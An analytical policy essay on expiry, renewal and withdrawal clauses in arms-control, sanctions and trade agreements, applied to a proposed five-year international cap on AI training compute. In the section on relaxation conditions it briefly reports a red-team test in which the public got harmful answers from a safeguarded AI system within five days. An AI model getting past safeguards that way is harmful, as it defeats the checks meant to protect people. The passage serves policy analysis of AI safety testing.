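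## Agreements that expire unless renewed

Under most sunset clauses, the existing rules lapse unless the parties act, whereas they stay in force when a scheduled review or an extraordinary session fails.

### What happens on the last day

Sunset clauses differ in who has to act to keep the rules alive, and in what happens if nobody does.

| Variant | What keeps the rules in force | If governments do nothing | Example |
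|---|---|---|---|
| Hard expiry | A new agreement | The rules lapse | SALT I, 1972 |
| One permitted extension | Consent of all parties, once only | The rules lapse | New START, 2010 |
| Renewal by vote | A majority of the parties | Depends on the treaty | NPT, 1968 |
| Automatic continuation | Nothing, unless a party objects | The rules continue | Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 |
| Expiry of single provisions | A new agreement on that provision | That provision lapses and the rest continues | Iran nuclear deal, 2015 |

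Automatic continuation can give each party the power to end the agreement for everyone, even though it looks like the safest variant. The Washington Naval Treaty limited the warships of five powers. Finke notes that after a minimum term of about 14 years, any of them could terminate it on two years' notice without giving a reason. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936, the earliest possible date. Britain, France and the United States signed a replacement that year without Japan.

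### SALT I

The 1972 Interim Agreement, part of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), froze the number of American and Soviet launchers for long-range nuclear missiles. Neither country could start building more fixed launchers on land, and the United States could have at most 710 on submarines and the Soviet Union 950. These limits would last five years "unless replaced earlier by an agreement on more complete measures" (Federation of American Scientists, *Interim Agreement*, 1972). The two governments also promised to keep negotiating.

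The United States tried to attach a consequence to missing the deadline. Its chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, said that if there was no fuller agreement within five years, his government would have grounds to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, a companion agreement on missile defences. The five years passed without a fuller agreement, but the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty until 2002.

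The negotiators started early enough to replace SALT I before it expired. In 1974 the American and Soviet leaders planned a successor to run from October 1977 to the end of 1985, and they saw good prospects of finishing it in 1975, according to Atomic Archive's *Vladivostok Agreement*. By May 1977 American officials were warning that they might not finish before SALT I expired that October, according to a press report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive. SALT I lapsed on 3 October 1977. The two countries signed SALT II twenty months later, in June 1979, but the United States never ratified it.

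Both governments nevertheless kept observing the old limits. In 1982 President Reagan decided not to undercut the expired agreement or the unratified one as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint, according to the Reagan Library (1986). The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260* records that he abandoned that policy on 27 May 1986, mainly because of what he described as repeated Soviet violations. By then the limits had lasted more than eight and a half years past the agreement's expiry.

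This evidence about what happens after an agreement lapses is encouraging, but it might not apply to AI. Each side could count the other's launchers by satellite, with or without a treaty. Satellites can also find a large data centre, but they cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or serving customers.

The freeze also went out of date while it was in force. It limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and it allowed modernisation. Both countries fitted missiles with several warheads each, so the same number of launchers posed a much larger threat.

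### The NPT in 1995

When the NPT's 25-year deadline arrived, its parties extended the treaty without updating it. Canada proposed indefinite extension on behalf of 103 states by the closing date for proposals, and eight more joined later. An Indonesian proposal to extend the treaty for fixed periods eventually had 14 sponsors. The treaty required only a majority, and the conference president concluded that indefinite extension had one, so he did not call a vote, according to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995).

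Malaysia, one of the supporters of fixed periods, disputed that the decision had consensus and would have preferred a secret ballot. It wanted the treaty to run for successive 25-year periods. It thought this would effectively make the treaty permanent while giving other states a recurring legal opportunity to judge whether the nuclear-weapon states were disarming.

States that doubted the indefinite extension obtained a package of promises instead, which Kimball and Rydell (2020) describe in *The NPT in 1995*. It included stronger reviews, a programme of disarmament steps and a resolution on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. One of the steps was to finish negotiating a ban on nuclear tests by September 1996. Governments adopted the text that month, but the ban has never entered into force. The Middle East promise was still unfulfilled in 2015, when the dispute over it caused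 that year's review conference to fail.

The deadline also distracted from the treaty's content. Vladimir Orlov, founder of the PIR Center, a Russian research group, argued that uncertainty about the extension had kept governments from focusing on other issues fundamental to non-proliferation. After settling the treaty's future, the same conference failed to agree on a declaration about how the treaty had worked since 1990, although the Acronym Institute reports that two of the three committees had almost finished their texts.

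### New START

The expiry of New START's predecessor, START I, did lead to an updated treaty. START I, a 1991 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, expired in December 2009. The United States and Russia signed New START four months later, and it entered into force in February 2011, fourteen months after START I expired. Both governments wanted a new treaty, and they had a working one to build on.

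New START allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and up to 18 inspections of the other's sites a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). The treaty had a ten-year term and permitted one extension of up to five years. The two governments agreed on the full five years in February 2021, two days before the treaty would have expired. The extension kept the same limits and inspections, and the treaty still did not cover shorter-range nuclear weapons or include China.

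The inspections had already stopped because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation. It promised to respect the main limits but stopped following the verification rules, according to NTI. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. The treaty had therefore lost much of its value before it ended.

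In September 2025 President Putin offered to respect New START's limits for another year, without verification. Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Six days later Russia's foreign minister said his country would keep to the limits as long as the United States did.

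American officials wanted a broader treaty that would cover all Russian nuclear weapons and restrain China's growing arsenal, but China refused to join talks. When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but no arms control negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The American complaint that New START was outdated had some merit, but letting the treaty lapse removed its existing limits without adding the missing ones.

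### The Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 deal between Iran and six powers (Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States) set different end dates for different restrictions. Iran agreed to limit its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, for ten years. Limits on enrichment levels and on its uranium stockpile were to last 15 years, monitoring of centrifuge production 20 years, and monitoring of uranium ore concentrate 25 years. Separate UN restrictions on arms sales were to end after five years, and those on missiles after eight.

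The 2015 Iran nuclear deal set its limits to expire in stages, so that Iran would regain freedom gradually as other countries gained confidence in its intentions. Critics thought this gave Iran a timetable for building up its nuclear programme legally. Trump cited the end dates as one of his reasons for withdrawing the United States in May 2018, more than two years before the first one. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019 and later enriched uranium to 60%, far above the deal's ceiling of 3.67%.

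The expiry date that mattered most in the end for the Iran nuclear deal was 18 October 2025, when the power to restore the old UN sanctions, known as snapback, was due to end. Under Security Council Resolution 2231, a participant in the deal could trigger snapback by reporting that Iran was seriously failing to comply. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

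On 28 August 2025, Britain, France and Germany invoked their power to restore UN sanctions on Iran. They offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran restored access for inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Russia and China proposed a six-month extension, but only four of the Security Council's 15 members voted for it. The sanctions returned at the end of September, about three weeks before the power would have lapsed. Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as unlawful and treated Resolution 2231, which had created the power, as having expired in October.

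With only weeks left before the deadline, the three European governments had to use their strongest means of pressure or lose it. This made them act after years of hesitation, but it led to neither an updated deal nor an extension.

### Why governments might still want an end date

The best argument for expiry is that it gets governments to deal with a treaty they would otherwise neglect. The United States and Russia extended New START in 2021 just before it would have lapsed, and European governments acted on Iran just before their power to do so would have lapsed. A deadline can also bring concessions early. Kimball and Rydell think American support for a nuclear test ban before the 1995 conference probably helped the conference succeed.

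An end date also makes an agreement easier to sign when nobody knows how the technology will develop. This fits the finding that states more often limit an agreement's duration when uncertainty is high. Finke expects governments to change their minds about AI's risks and benefits faster than they do in other fields. He argues that they are more likely to break the agreement if they see no lawful way out.

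A treaty with no end date can still give states a way out through a right to withdraw, which releases only the state that leaves, whereas expiry releases every state at once. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by Aaron Scher and colleagues, has no time limit but lets a state leave on 12 months' notice. During that year the state must help the other parties certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after leaving. If it tries to build such AI anyway, they may take protective action against it. The draft's commentary also suggests putting important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if a party withdrew.

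A state that must give up its AI infrastructure to leave a treaty has little freedom to change its mind. Governments unsure about AI's dangers might find a five-year commitment easier to accept than a permanent one with that penalty for leaving.

Expiry can also remove rules that are no longer useful. If removing a rule requires an amendment, a government that benefits from the rule can block its removal by refusing consent, whereas a rule can lapse without anyone's agreement. This would help with a compute threshold that had come to cover many harmless models. But an expiry date applies to useful rules as well as obsolete ones, unless the parties have given them different dates.

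### Preparing for the end

Parties that expect an agreement to lapse can prepare for its end while still obeying it. Japanese designers began work on the battleship *Yamato* in 1934, the year Japan gave notice under the Washington Naval Treaty. Construction started in 1937, after the treaty had lapsed, and the finished ship displaced nearly twice the 35,000 tons the treaty had allowed.

New START left both countries with warheads in storage that they could put back on missiles. The day after it expired, the American official Thomas DiNanno mentioned the American reserve as an option for the president. Liang reports that Rose Gottemoeller, the treaty's chief American negotiator, warned senators that Russia could add warheads faster if the United States began to expand its deployed force. A party that can build up quickly gains most from the first months without limits, and fear that the other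 side will move first gives each a reason to hurry.

Finke expects the same problem with AI. Developers confident that governments would not renew a limit could use the time before expiry to prepare for larger training runs. Governments might have to restrict these preparations too, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. The expiry date would also give companies and others a common moment to lobby against renewal.

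Preparations for a treaty's expiry could be very large if the treaty limited training but let companies keep buying chips to run existing models. If companies' computing capacity grew fivefold a year, in line with the recent growth of frontier training runs, then by the end of a five-year cap they could carry out a training run 3,125 times as large as the cap allowed. If capacity only doubled each year, the run could still be 32 times as large. Raising the cap tenfold a year, instead of lifting it all at once, would spread the 3,125-fold increase over about three and a half years and give governments a chance to stop if the bigger models proved dangerous.

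Expiry can also remove protection when it is most needed. When New START ended, Russia was at war in Ukraine, and the UN warned that the risk of nuclear use was at its highest in decades (Sobhan, 2026, *New START*). The timing was partly bad luck, but hostility also made renewal less likely, so an agreement is most at risk of lapsing when the parties trust each other least. Expiry is a further concern for AI because models would probably be much more capable at the end of a five-year agreement than at the start.

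### Finke's five-year agreement

Finke's July 2026 proposal uses an end date to gain time for the harder decision of when it would be safe to let AI development go further. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap the computation used to train a model, while some countries with weaker AI industries remain outside the agreement.

The parties would set up a new organisation at the start. During the five years, it would draft "relaxation conditions" for raising the limit in steps. The conditions would have to address AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse, and catastrophic effects on society. The organisation could propose the conditions but not impose them. If the parties had not accepted them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. As a variation, Finke suggests that agreement among a chosen group of parties might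 be enough to move to the next phase. He gives no calculation for the five-year term or the two-year extension.

Finke's model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose parties committed mainly to research and agreed on binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. He reverses the order because AI develops much faster than ozone depletion did. Under his proposal, restrictions begin at once and the parties agree later on the conditions for relaxing them.

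Writing those conditions would be difficult. Finke considers requiring a capable model that produces no harmful output under attack. In a test he describes, people spent about 3,000 hours attacking a safeguarded system, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developer opened a challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. An organisation that relied on the first test would have relaxed the limit too soon.

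He grades the possible conditions on four criteria. Accuracy, the one he considers most important, means how well a condition captures whether governments have dealt with the risks. Next come how far it preserves sovereignty, how easily everyone can verify it, and whether earlier treaties have used it successfully. These are some of his grades:

| Condition | Accuracy | Preserves sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
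|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Progress in preparing for the risks | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

A fixed time limit is easy to verify, but it expires whether or not AI has become safer, so Finke treats it as a stopgap. The grades are his own judgments, and the high grade he gives time limits for precedent looks generous. Treaties have often used them, but SALT I and New START both expired without a replacement in force.

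### Four months' notice

Finke would also let a party withdraw early if extraordinary events made that necessary. To choose the notice period, he imagines a country outside the agreement that was well behind but has now obtained enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and started building a data centre for them. The notice period should be short enough that the parties are free to train larger models before that country catches up.

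Finke assumes that a run at the limit needs roughly one large American data centre. The fastest planned construction of a one-gigawatt site takes 12 months, but he bases the notice period on the record for any frontier data centre, which is four months. A party that gave notice when a rival started building would then be free to act when the site opened. Four months is fairly short by historical standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in a study he cites. SALT I required six months' notice and New START required three.

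The calculation works only if the parties notice the construction at once. If they discovered it two months late, they would remain bound for two months after the site opened. The outsider would still have to train its model, though, which would give the parties some extra time. Finke adds that the period should change if builders get faster, and that he would leave out the withdrawal clause if every country capable of frontier AI had joined.

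Under the 12-month notice in Scher's draft, the rival site could operate for eight months before a party was free to respond. That draft gives priority to preventing a departing state from building dangerous AI, while Finke's clause is meant to let the parties stay ahead of an outsider. Four months would give the remaining parties very little time to arrange new safeguards if the United States or China left.

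### A five-year cap and improving algorithms

The table shows how long a tenfold safety margin would last under such a cap, and how large a margin would have to be to last the full term, assuming the cap took effect immediately.

| Efficiency gain per year | Tenfold margin lasts | Remainder of the five-year term | Margin needed for five years | Margin needed with the two-year extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
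| 3-fold | 25 months | 35 months | 243 | 2,187 |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 45 months | 7,776 | About 280,000 |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 50 months | About 1 million | About 270 million |

Even at the slowest rate of efficiency doubling, the cap would stop serving its purpose less than halfway through the term. If the cap itself halved that rate, the tenfold margin would last 50 months, still ten months short of the full term. Governments might then spend the fifth year debating whether to relax a limit that was already too loose.

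Finke accepts that better algorithms and training data would keep improving models under his cap, so it is fairer to judge the agreement by how much time it would gain than by whether it would stop progress. Suppose efficiency improves threefold a year and training computation would otherwise grow fivefold. Effective computation, which is the product of the two, would then grow 15-fold a year without a cap and threefold with one. Five years under the cap would bring as much progress as about two years without it, a gain of about three years. The gain would be a little under two and a half years if efficiency grew sixfold a year, and a little under two if it grew sixteenfold.

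Those years would be valuable if governments used them to prepare, but most of the gain could disappear soon after expiry. If companies had kept adding chips at the old pace, their first unrestricted training runs could make up the whole difference in effective computation. In practice they would probably need longer, because they would have no experience of training at that scale. The step-by-step increases Finke envisages would slow the rebound, but only if the parties had agreed on the conditions for them. Without agreed conditions or an extension, the cap would end all at once.

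The drafting organisation would also have less than five years to do its work. If governments had to ratify the next phase, negotiation and ratification would take about two years at best, so the organisation would need to finish its proposals by the end of year three to avoid a gap. The parties could save much of that time by agreeing in the original text that they can adopt relaxation conditions without ratifying them.

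A shorter term would keep closer pace with algorithmic progress but leave less time for diplomacy. If efficiency tripled each year, a two-year agreement would end just before its tenfold margin ran out. If its replacement also took two years to negotiate and ratify, governments would have to start negotiating the day the first agreement took effect, before they had learned anything from it. A five-year term avoids that problem, but it needs either a margin in the hundreds or someone with the power to lower the cap during the term, and Finke's relaxation conditions can only raise it.

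## Bargaining power and breakdown at renewal

A shorter term also means more renewals, and at each one a government whose consent the others need can ask for something in return. This holdout leverage is greatest when that government would lose little if the treaty lapsed and the others would lose a lot.

### A treaty among three states

Suppose states A, B and C each gain 10 a year from a treaty, get nothing if it lapses, and must all consent to renew it. They can give one another money, access to chips or concessions in other negotiations. Just before the treaty expires, A announces that it will sign only if B and C each give it benefits worth 9 a year. If they believe A, they should agree, because keeping 1 is better than getting nothing. A would then receive 28 of the 30 that the treaty produces each year.

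B and C have good reason to doubt A's threat, since A would lose its own 10 by carrying it out. They can also make the same threat. If each party holds out for 15, their demands add up to 45, and the treaty lapses even though all three wanted to keep it.

The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule in economics, predicts what equally skilled negotiators would settle on. Each state receives what it would have had without an agreement, and the three share the rest equally. If S is the treaty's total value and d is each state's default payoff, A receives

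d_A + (S − d_A − d_B − d_C) / 3

When all the defaults are zero, each state keeps its 10 and none can extract more from the others. If A could protect itself well enough to keep 7 a year without a treaty, only 23 would be left to share, and A would end up with 14.7 while B and C got 7.7 each. If A could get 12 on its own, it would rather let the treaty lapse than renew it on the old terms, and B and C would have to give up 4 each to keep it. If the three defaults added up to more than 30, no payment could save the treaty.

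If the treaty continues by default, A cannot demand concessions in return for renewing it, and a state that wants a change has to win over the states that do not. Suppose an amendment would give B and C another 4 a year each and leave A 2 a year worse off. A loses nothing by refusing, so B and C must offer it at least 2 a year in compensation, and it may hold out for most of their combined gain of 8. If the treaty were about to lapse, B could refuse to renew it without the amendment, and A would have to choose between an amended treaty worth 8 a year to it and no treaty, which would give it nothing. When a treaty continues by default, states that want change have that leverage only if they can credibly threaten to leave.

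Continuation also favours a state that benefits from outdated rules. Suppose a compute threshold becomes so outdated that the treaty is worth only 4 a year each to B and C, while A, whose companies profit from the loophole, still gains 10. An update that restored the total to 30 would add 12, and an equal split of that gain would raise A's benefit to 14. A would therefore do better by delaying the review than it did when the treaty was new.

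| If the parties agree on nothing | Default payoffs of A, B and C | Predicted result for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| The treaty lapses and all lose equally | 0, 0, 0 | 10, 10, 10 |
| The treaty lapses, but A can partly protect itself | 7, 0, 0 | 14.7, 7.7, 7.7 |
| The treaty lapses and A prefers that | 12, 0, 0 | 18, 6, 6 |
| The treaty continues and still works | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10 |
| The treaty continues but is outdated | 10, 4, 4 | 14, 8, 8 |

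The formula assumes that everyone knows everyone else's default. In practice, A has to guess how much B and C will concede. Suppose A could ask for 4 in total and be sure of getting it, or ask for 8 with an 80% chance of success. Asking for 4 would leave A with 14. Asking for 8 would leave it with 18 if the others agreed and nothing if they refused, an average of 14.4. A government that cared only about the average would ask for 8 and accept a 20% chance that the treaty would lapse. If A could keep 7 after a lapse, the average would rise to 15.8, so a state with a good alternative has more reason to risk a breakdown.

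### The arithmetic of repeated renewals

If each renewal fails with probability p, independently of the others, an agreement survives n renewals with probability (1 − p)^n. When p is 10%, the agreement survives one renewal 90% of the time, five renewals 59% of the time and ten renewals 35% of the time. The table applies this formula to a ten-year period, including any renewal due on the period's last day.

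| Length of each term | Renewals in ten years | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Five years | 2 | 81% |
| Two years | 5 | 59% |
| One year | 10 | 35% |
| Six months | 20 | 12% |
| 120 days | 30 | 4% |

Yearly renewals would be as safe as five-yearly ones only if the risk of breakdown at each fell from 10% to about 2%. It might fall part of the way, because a government gives up less by agreeing to one more year than by agreeing to five.

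The calculation also treats all agreements as equally fragile. Suppose half of them have a 2% risk at each renewal and half have an 18% risk, which still averages 10%. Then 48% survive ten renewals instead of 35%, because about 82% of the low-risk agreements last. An agreement that has already survived ten renewals is probably low-risk, and its risk at the next renewal is only about 4%.

Independence is a more doubtful assumption, because the dispute that endangers one renewal may still be going on at the next. If the danger is a war or a change of government, more frequent renewals make it more likely that one falls due while relations are bad, although they do not make the event itself more likely. A two-year crisis is certain to include a yearly renewal date but has only a 40% chance of including a five-yearly one.

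### Grain exports from Ukraine

Russia, Türkiye and Ukraine agreed in July 2022 to let ships carry food and fertiliser safely out of three Ukrainian ports during the war, under the United Nations' *Initiative on the Safe Transportation of Grain and Foodstuffs from Ukrainian Ports*. The deal ran for 120 days and by default renewed for the same period unless a party gave notice to end or change it. But the ships needed Russia's promise of safe passage, so Russia could make new demands whenever the deal was due to expire.

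Russia suspended its participation in the Black Sea grain deal in late October 2022, three weeks before the first term ended. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, postponed a trip to Algiers to work on bringing Russia back, according to the United Nations' *statement attributable the spokesperson for the secretary general* (2022). Russia returned within days. The parties extended the deal for 120 days in November, although Moscow said that its own demands had not yet been fully addressed, according to Marine Link's *Black Sea Grain Export Deal Extended* (2022).

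In March 2023 Ukraine announced a 120-day extension of the grain deal and Russia announced 60 days, according to Fastmarkets' *Ukraine officials claim grain deal extended for 120 days*. Russia's shorter term prevailed, and another 60-day extension in May kept the deal in force until 17 July, when Russia ended it. By then ships had carried more than 32 million tonnes of food under the deal, according to UNRIC's *The Secretary-General press remarks on the Black Sea Initiative* (2023).

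SABC News' *unsg expresses deep regret at termination of black sea grain initiative* reports that Russia said it ended the initiative because Western sanctions still obstructed its own food and fertiliser exports. The UN had spent a year trying to remove those obstacles under a separate memorandum with Moscow. Guterres said that Russian grain exports had reached high volumes and that fertiliser exports were close to full recovery, according to TASS's *Russia terminates commitment on memorandum with UN on grain deal*. In a statement quoted by FoodBev (2023), Russia's foreign ministry said it wanted "concrete results, and not promises and assurances" before Russia would return.

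Holding out did not get Russia all it wanted. In August 2023 Ukraine opened its own shipping route along the western coast of the Black Sea, so the lapse hurt Ukraine less than losing all its sea exports would have. In the model's terms, Ukraine's default payoff turned out to be well above zero.

### Aid to Syria and sanctions on North Korea

The UN Security Council first allowed aid convoys to enter Syria without the government's consent in July 2014, under Resolution 2165. The permission lasted 180 days and covered four border crossings. The Council renewed it ten times, for six or twelve months at a time. Russia, Syria's ally, could veto each renewal, and in 2020 it used this power to cut the number of crossings from four to two and then to one.

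In July 2023, Brazil and Switzerland proposed extending the permission by nine months. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed the text. Russia's own draft offered six months, with different conditions, but only China joined it in support, and the permission lapsed. Syria's government then agreed to let the UN keep using the main crossing. Aid could continue, but it now depended on the consent of a government that the Council had deliberately bypassed. Russia could refuse a compromise because the permission would lapse without one, which suited its ally Syria.

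A UN panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea ended in a similar way. The Council created it in 2009 and renewed it 14 times, usually for about a year, but the sanctions had no end date. In March 2024 Russia asked that the sanctions also require regular renewal, and when other members refused, it vetoed the panel's next term. The panel stopped work at the end of April. North Korea's legal obligations did not change, but the UN lost its main source of independent reports on violations, including arms shipments to Russia. An AI treaty with permanent limits would have the same weakness if its inspectors needed a new mandate every year.

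Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team in October 2024. The team can publish findings but lacks the UN Security Council's authority.

### European sanctions on Russia

The European Union's economic sanctions on Russia have survived far more renewals. The EU introduced them in July 2014 and has renewed them unanimously about every six months since 2015. Hungary has repeatedly used its vote to bargain. In January 2025, it agreed to a renewal after the European Commission issued a statement on energy security. That March, when a separate list of sanctioned people came up for renewal, the EU dropped four names after Hungary objected.

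These concessions were small compared with the sanctions. Hungary's partners also had other ways to reward or punish it, since EU members constantly negotiate about budgets and laws. The parties to an AI treaty might have no such dealings with one another. The United States and China do negotiate over tariffs and export controls, but disputes over these can also make a renewal harder.

On 12 December 2025 the EU removed the largest item from this bargaining when it barred the return of about €210 billion of Russian central bank assets. It used an emergency economic power that needs only a qualified majority (a weighted vote of the member states), and Hungary and Slovakia voted against. The freeze no longer needs renewal every six months, so a single government cannot end it by withholding consent. The other sanctions still need unanimous renewal.

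Other governments could not have copied this move in the Security Council, where Russia has a veto, because the EU relied on a power already in its treaties. The members of an AI treaty would likewise have to agree at the start on a way to renew it without unanimity.

### What the four records say about the risk

| Arrangement | Successful renewals | Chance of that many at a 10% risk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
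| Black Sea grain deal | 3 | 73% | Ended in July 2023 |
| Cross-border aid to Syria | 10 | 35% | Ended in July 2023 |
| North Korea panel | 14 | 23% | Ended in April 2024 |
| EU economic sanctions on Russia | More than 20 by the end of 2025 | Under 12% | In force at the end of 2025 |

Three failures in about 50 attempts give an average risk of roughly 6%, but all three came after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Before the invasion, the Security Council renewed the Syrian and North Korean mandates a total of 20 times, one of those times a day late. From the invasion to the end of March 2024, those two mandates and the grain deal came up for renewal ten times in total. Three of these renewals failed, two of them within a week of each other, and Russia was responsible for all three.

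If every renewal had carried an independent 10% risk of failure, the chance of 20 successes followed by at least three failures in the next ten would have been below 1%. The cases are not a random sample, so that figure only illustrates how poorly the constant-risk model fits. More plausibly, the risk was very low while Russia saw some benefit in cooperating and about 30% once it did not. A negotiator who estimated the risk from the years before 2022 would have thought the two UN mandates almost safe.

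A shorter term can be a concession to the holdout, because it lets the holdout bargain again sooner. Russia cut the grain deal's extensions from 120 days to 60, and it obtained six-month terms for Syrian aid instead of the usual twelve. Short terms may therefore be a sign that an agreement is already in trouble as well as a cause of that trouble, which partly explains the poor record of short-term agreements.

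### The North American trade review

The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) links a review to an expiry date, but leaves ten years between them. It entered into force on 1 July 2020 and ends after 16 years unless all three countries confirm that they want another 16. Article 34.7 (reproduced in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*) required them to meet after six years and say whether they wanted to extend it. If all had agreed, the next review would have followed within six years. If any country does not confirm, the three must meet every year until they agree or the treaty expires. Nearly $2 trillion a year in commerce depends on the agreement, according to Percival (2026) in *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact*.

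American negotiators originally wanted the USMCA to end after five years unless the president chose to continue it. One official argued that bringing countries together to update an agreement takes political pressure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review* (2026). Canada and Mexico objected that a five-year limit would discourage investment. The three countries compromised on a 16-year term with a review after six years.

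The United States openly intended the clause as a source of leverage. In December 2025 the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, reminded Congress that his predecessor wanted the country never again to have "permanently given away its economic leverage or become hostage to outdated rules". In *Opening Statement for House Ways and Means and Senate Finance Committees*, Greer (2025) said he would recommend renewal only if the other two countries resolved a long list of American complaints.

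He wanted Mexico to enforce its labour and environmental laws better, change its energy policies and stop encouraging the use of parts from outside North America. He wanted Canada to open its dairy market and deal with American objections to its laws on online streaming and news and to provincial bans on American alcohol. He wanted both countries to agree to stricter rules on which goods qualify for duty-free trade, and to bring their tariffs, export controls and investment screening closer to those of the United States.

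Greer could already list concessions from both countries. Mexico had reformed its intellectual property rules, brought its export controls closer to American ones and proposed higher tariffs on more than 1,400 products from countries including China. Canada had made a concession on its planned tax on digital companies and removed retaliatory tariffs on over $20 billion of American exports. The review probably contributed to these changes, but the United States had also imposed new tariffs on both countries in February 2025, and Greer's account does not show how much each mattered.

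On 1 July 2026 Canada and Mexico confirmed that they wanted to extend the USMCA. The United States "did not agree to renew the USMCA in its current ..." (USTR, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the USMCA Joint Review*, 2026). The agreement stays in force until 2036, and the three heads of government can still extend it at any time by confirming in writing (White & Case, *USMCA 2026 Joint Review*, 2026).

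The United States has since bargained with its neighbours separately. Mexico's president said on 27 November that the two countries had settled about 90 American complaints about trade barriers other than tariffs, according to The Rio Times' *Mexico Says 90 US Trade Disputes Are Settled* (2026). No American official had confirmed this, and the wider talks remained open.

Talks with Canada collapsed on 21 August. Greer says Canada walked away from a nearly finished deal, while Prime Minister Mark Carney blames late American demands to limit Canada's trade agreements with other countries (Rio Times, *US-Canada Tariff Talks Face a 50% Deadline*, 2026). An extra 50% duty on listed Canadian goods took effect the next day, including those that qualify for duty-free treatment under the USMCA. Trump has also threatened a 50% tariff on Canadian cars, trucks and parts from 1 January 2027.

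So far the review has drawn concessions but produced neither a revised agreement nor a renewal. It has also kept the agreement in force during a serious dispute, which a five-year expiry date would have made harder. Because the agreement runs until 2036, the United States and its neighbours lose almost nothing immediately by refusing to renew. The immediate harm falls on companies that must decide now whether to build factories that will operate after 2036. Legal 500's *The USMCA After July 1, 2026, Review* (2026) warns that companies may hesitate to invest and that the United States could use the yearly reviews to demand further concessions.

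An AI treaty with this design would keep its limits in force for years after a failed review, which would protect it from sudden collapse. But a compute threshold would become more outdated throughout the dispute and, unlike trade rules, could not go ten years without an update.

### Whether permanent treaties are any safer

Members can usually withdraw from a treaty that has no end date, so the threat of breakdown remains. A party can leave the NPT on three months' notice and the USMCA on six. The United States could have made the same demands in 2026 by threatening to withdraw, so on this view an expiry date only sets a time for a threat that always exists.

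A threat to withdraw differs from a threat to let the whole treaty lapse mainly in what the remaining parties keep. When one country leaves the USMCA, the agreement continues for the other two. In the earlier example, A could get 7 a year alone. If B and C could still get 6 each from a treaty without A, A's predicted share would fall from 14.7 to 10.7, barely above its original 10. The threat to withdraw is much weaker because B and C lose less if A carries it out.

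That protection depends on who leaves. If A hosts most of the leading AI developers, a treaty without it might be worth only 1 a year to B and to C, and A's share would be 14, almost as much as under a lapse. The United States or China could extract nearly the same concessions from a permanent AI treaty as from one that expires. A small country without frontier developers could not, because the others would lose little if it left, but a unanimous renewal rule would give it a veto. This is a strong reason not to require unanimity for renewal, even if the treaty has an end date.

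Withdrawal also requires a government to act and take the blame, whereas an agreement can lapse because a government is divided, distracted or tired of negotiating. But a government can choose when to threaten withdrawal, perhaps when the others are least prepared, while everyone knows the renewal date in advance.

The end of the grain deal shows how little withdrawal and expiry can differ. UNSDG's *UN chief regrets Russia's decision to withdraw from grain deal* calls it a withdrawal in the title and an expiry in the text. Russia's letter said "terminated", according to a UN spokesperson quoted in Ukrinform's *Russia withdraws security guarantees for grain corridor by leaving agreement*. Without Russia's promise of safe passage, the other parties had nothing left to continue. The same was true of the two-country arms control agreements that lapsed, because neither side could carry on alone.

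### When the technical lead changes

Bargaining power can shift between renewals even if the treaty does not change. In the American midterm elections of November 2026, voters showed that they cared about the cost of living and gave Democrats both chambers of Congress. CityNews' *Trade negotiator says interim deal possible after U.S. midterms sent clear message* (2026) reports that Canada's chief trade negotiator, Janice Charette, thought an interim deal might now be possible. Trump said that Canada was feeling "emboldened". Neither government could have known the election result at the July review, four months earlier.

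AI progress itself could shift bargaining power. A state with better models would probably do better in an unrestricted race, so it would have less to fear from a lapse. Suppose that without a treaty the leader, A, would get 8 a year, its closest rival, B, would get 2, and C would get nothing. From a treaty worth 30 a year in total, A can expect 14.7, B 8.7 and C 6.7. If B has overtaken A by the next renewal, A and B swap shares, and A loses 6 a year.

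B only has to draw level with A. If it does, and each could expect 5 a year without a treaty, each would get 11.7. B could catch up between two yearly renewals, since AISI found that leading Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks.

A and B would therefore disagree about how long the treaty term should be. A leader that expects others to catch up would want to lock in its favourable terms for many years. A rival that expects to gain ground would prefer an early renewal, and could not credibly promise to leave its future advantage unused. The leader might then refuse any treaty that slowed it down, for fear of facing a stronger rival with the same demands a year later.

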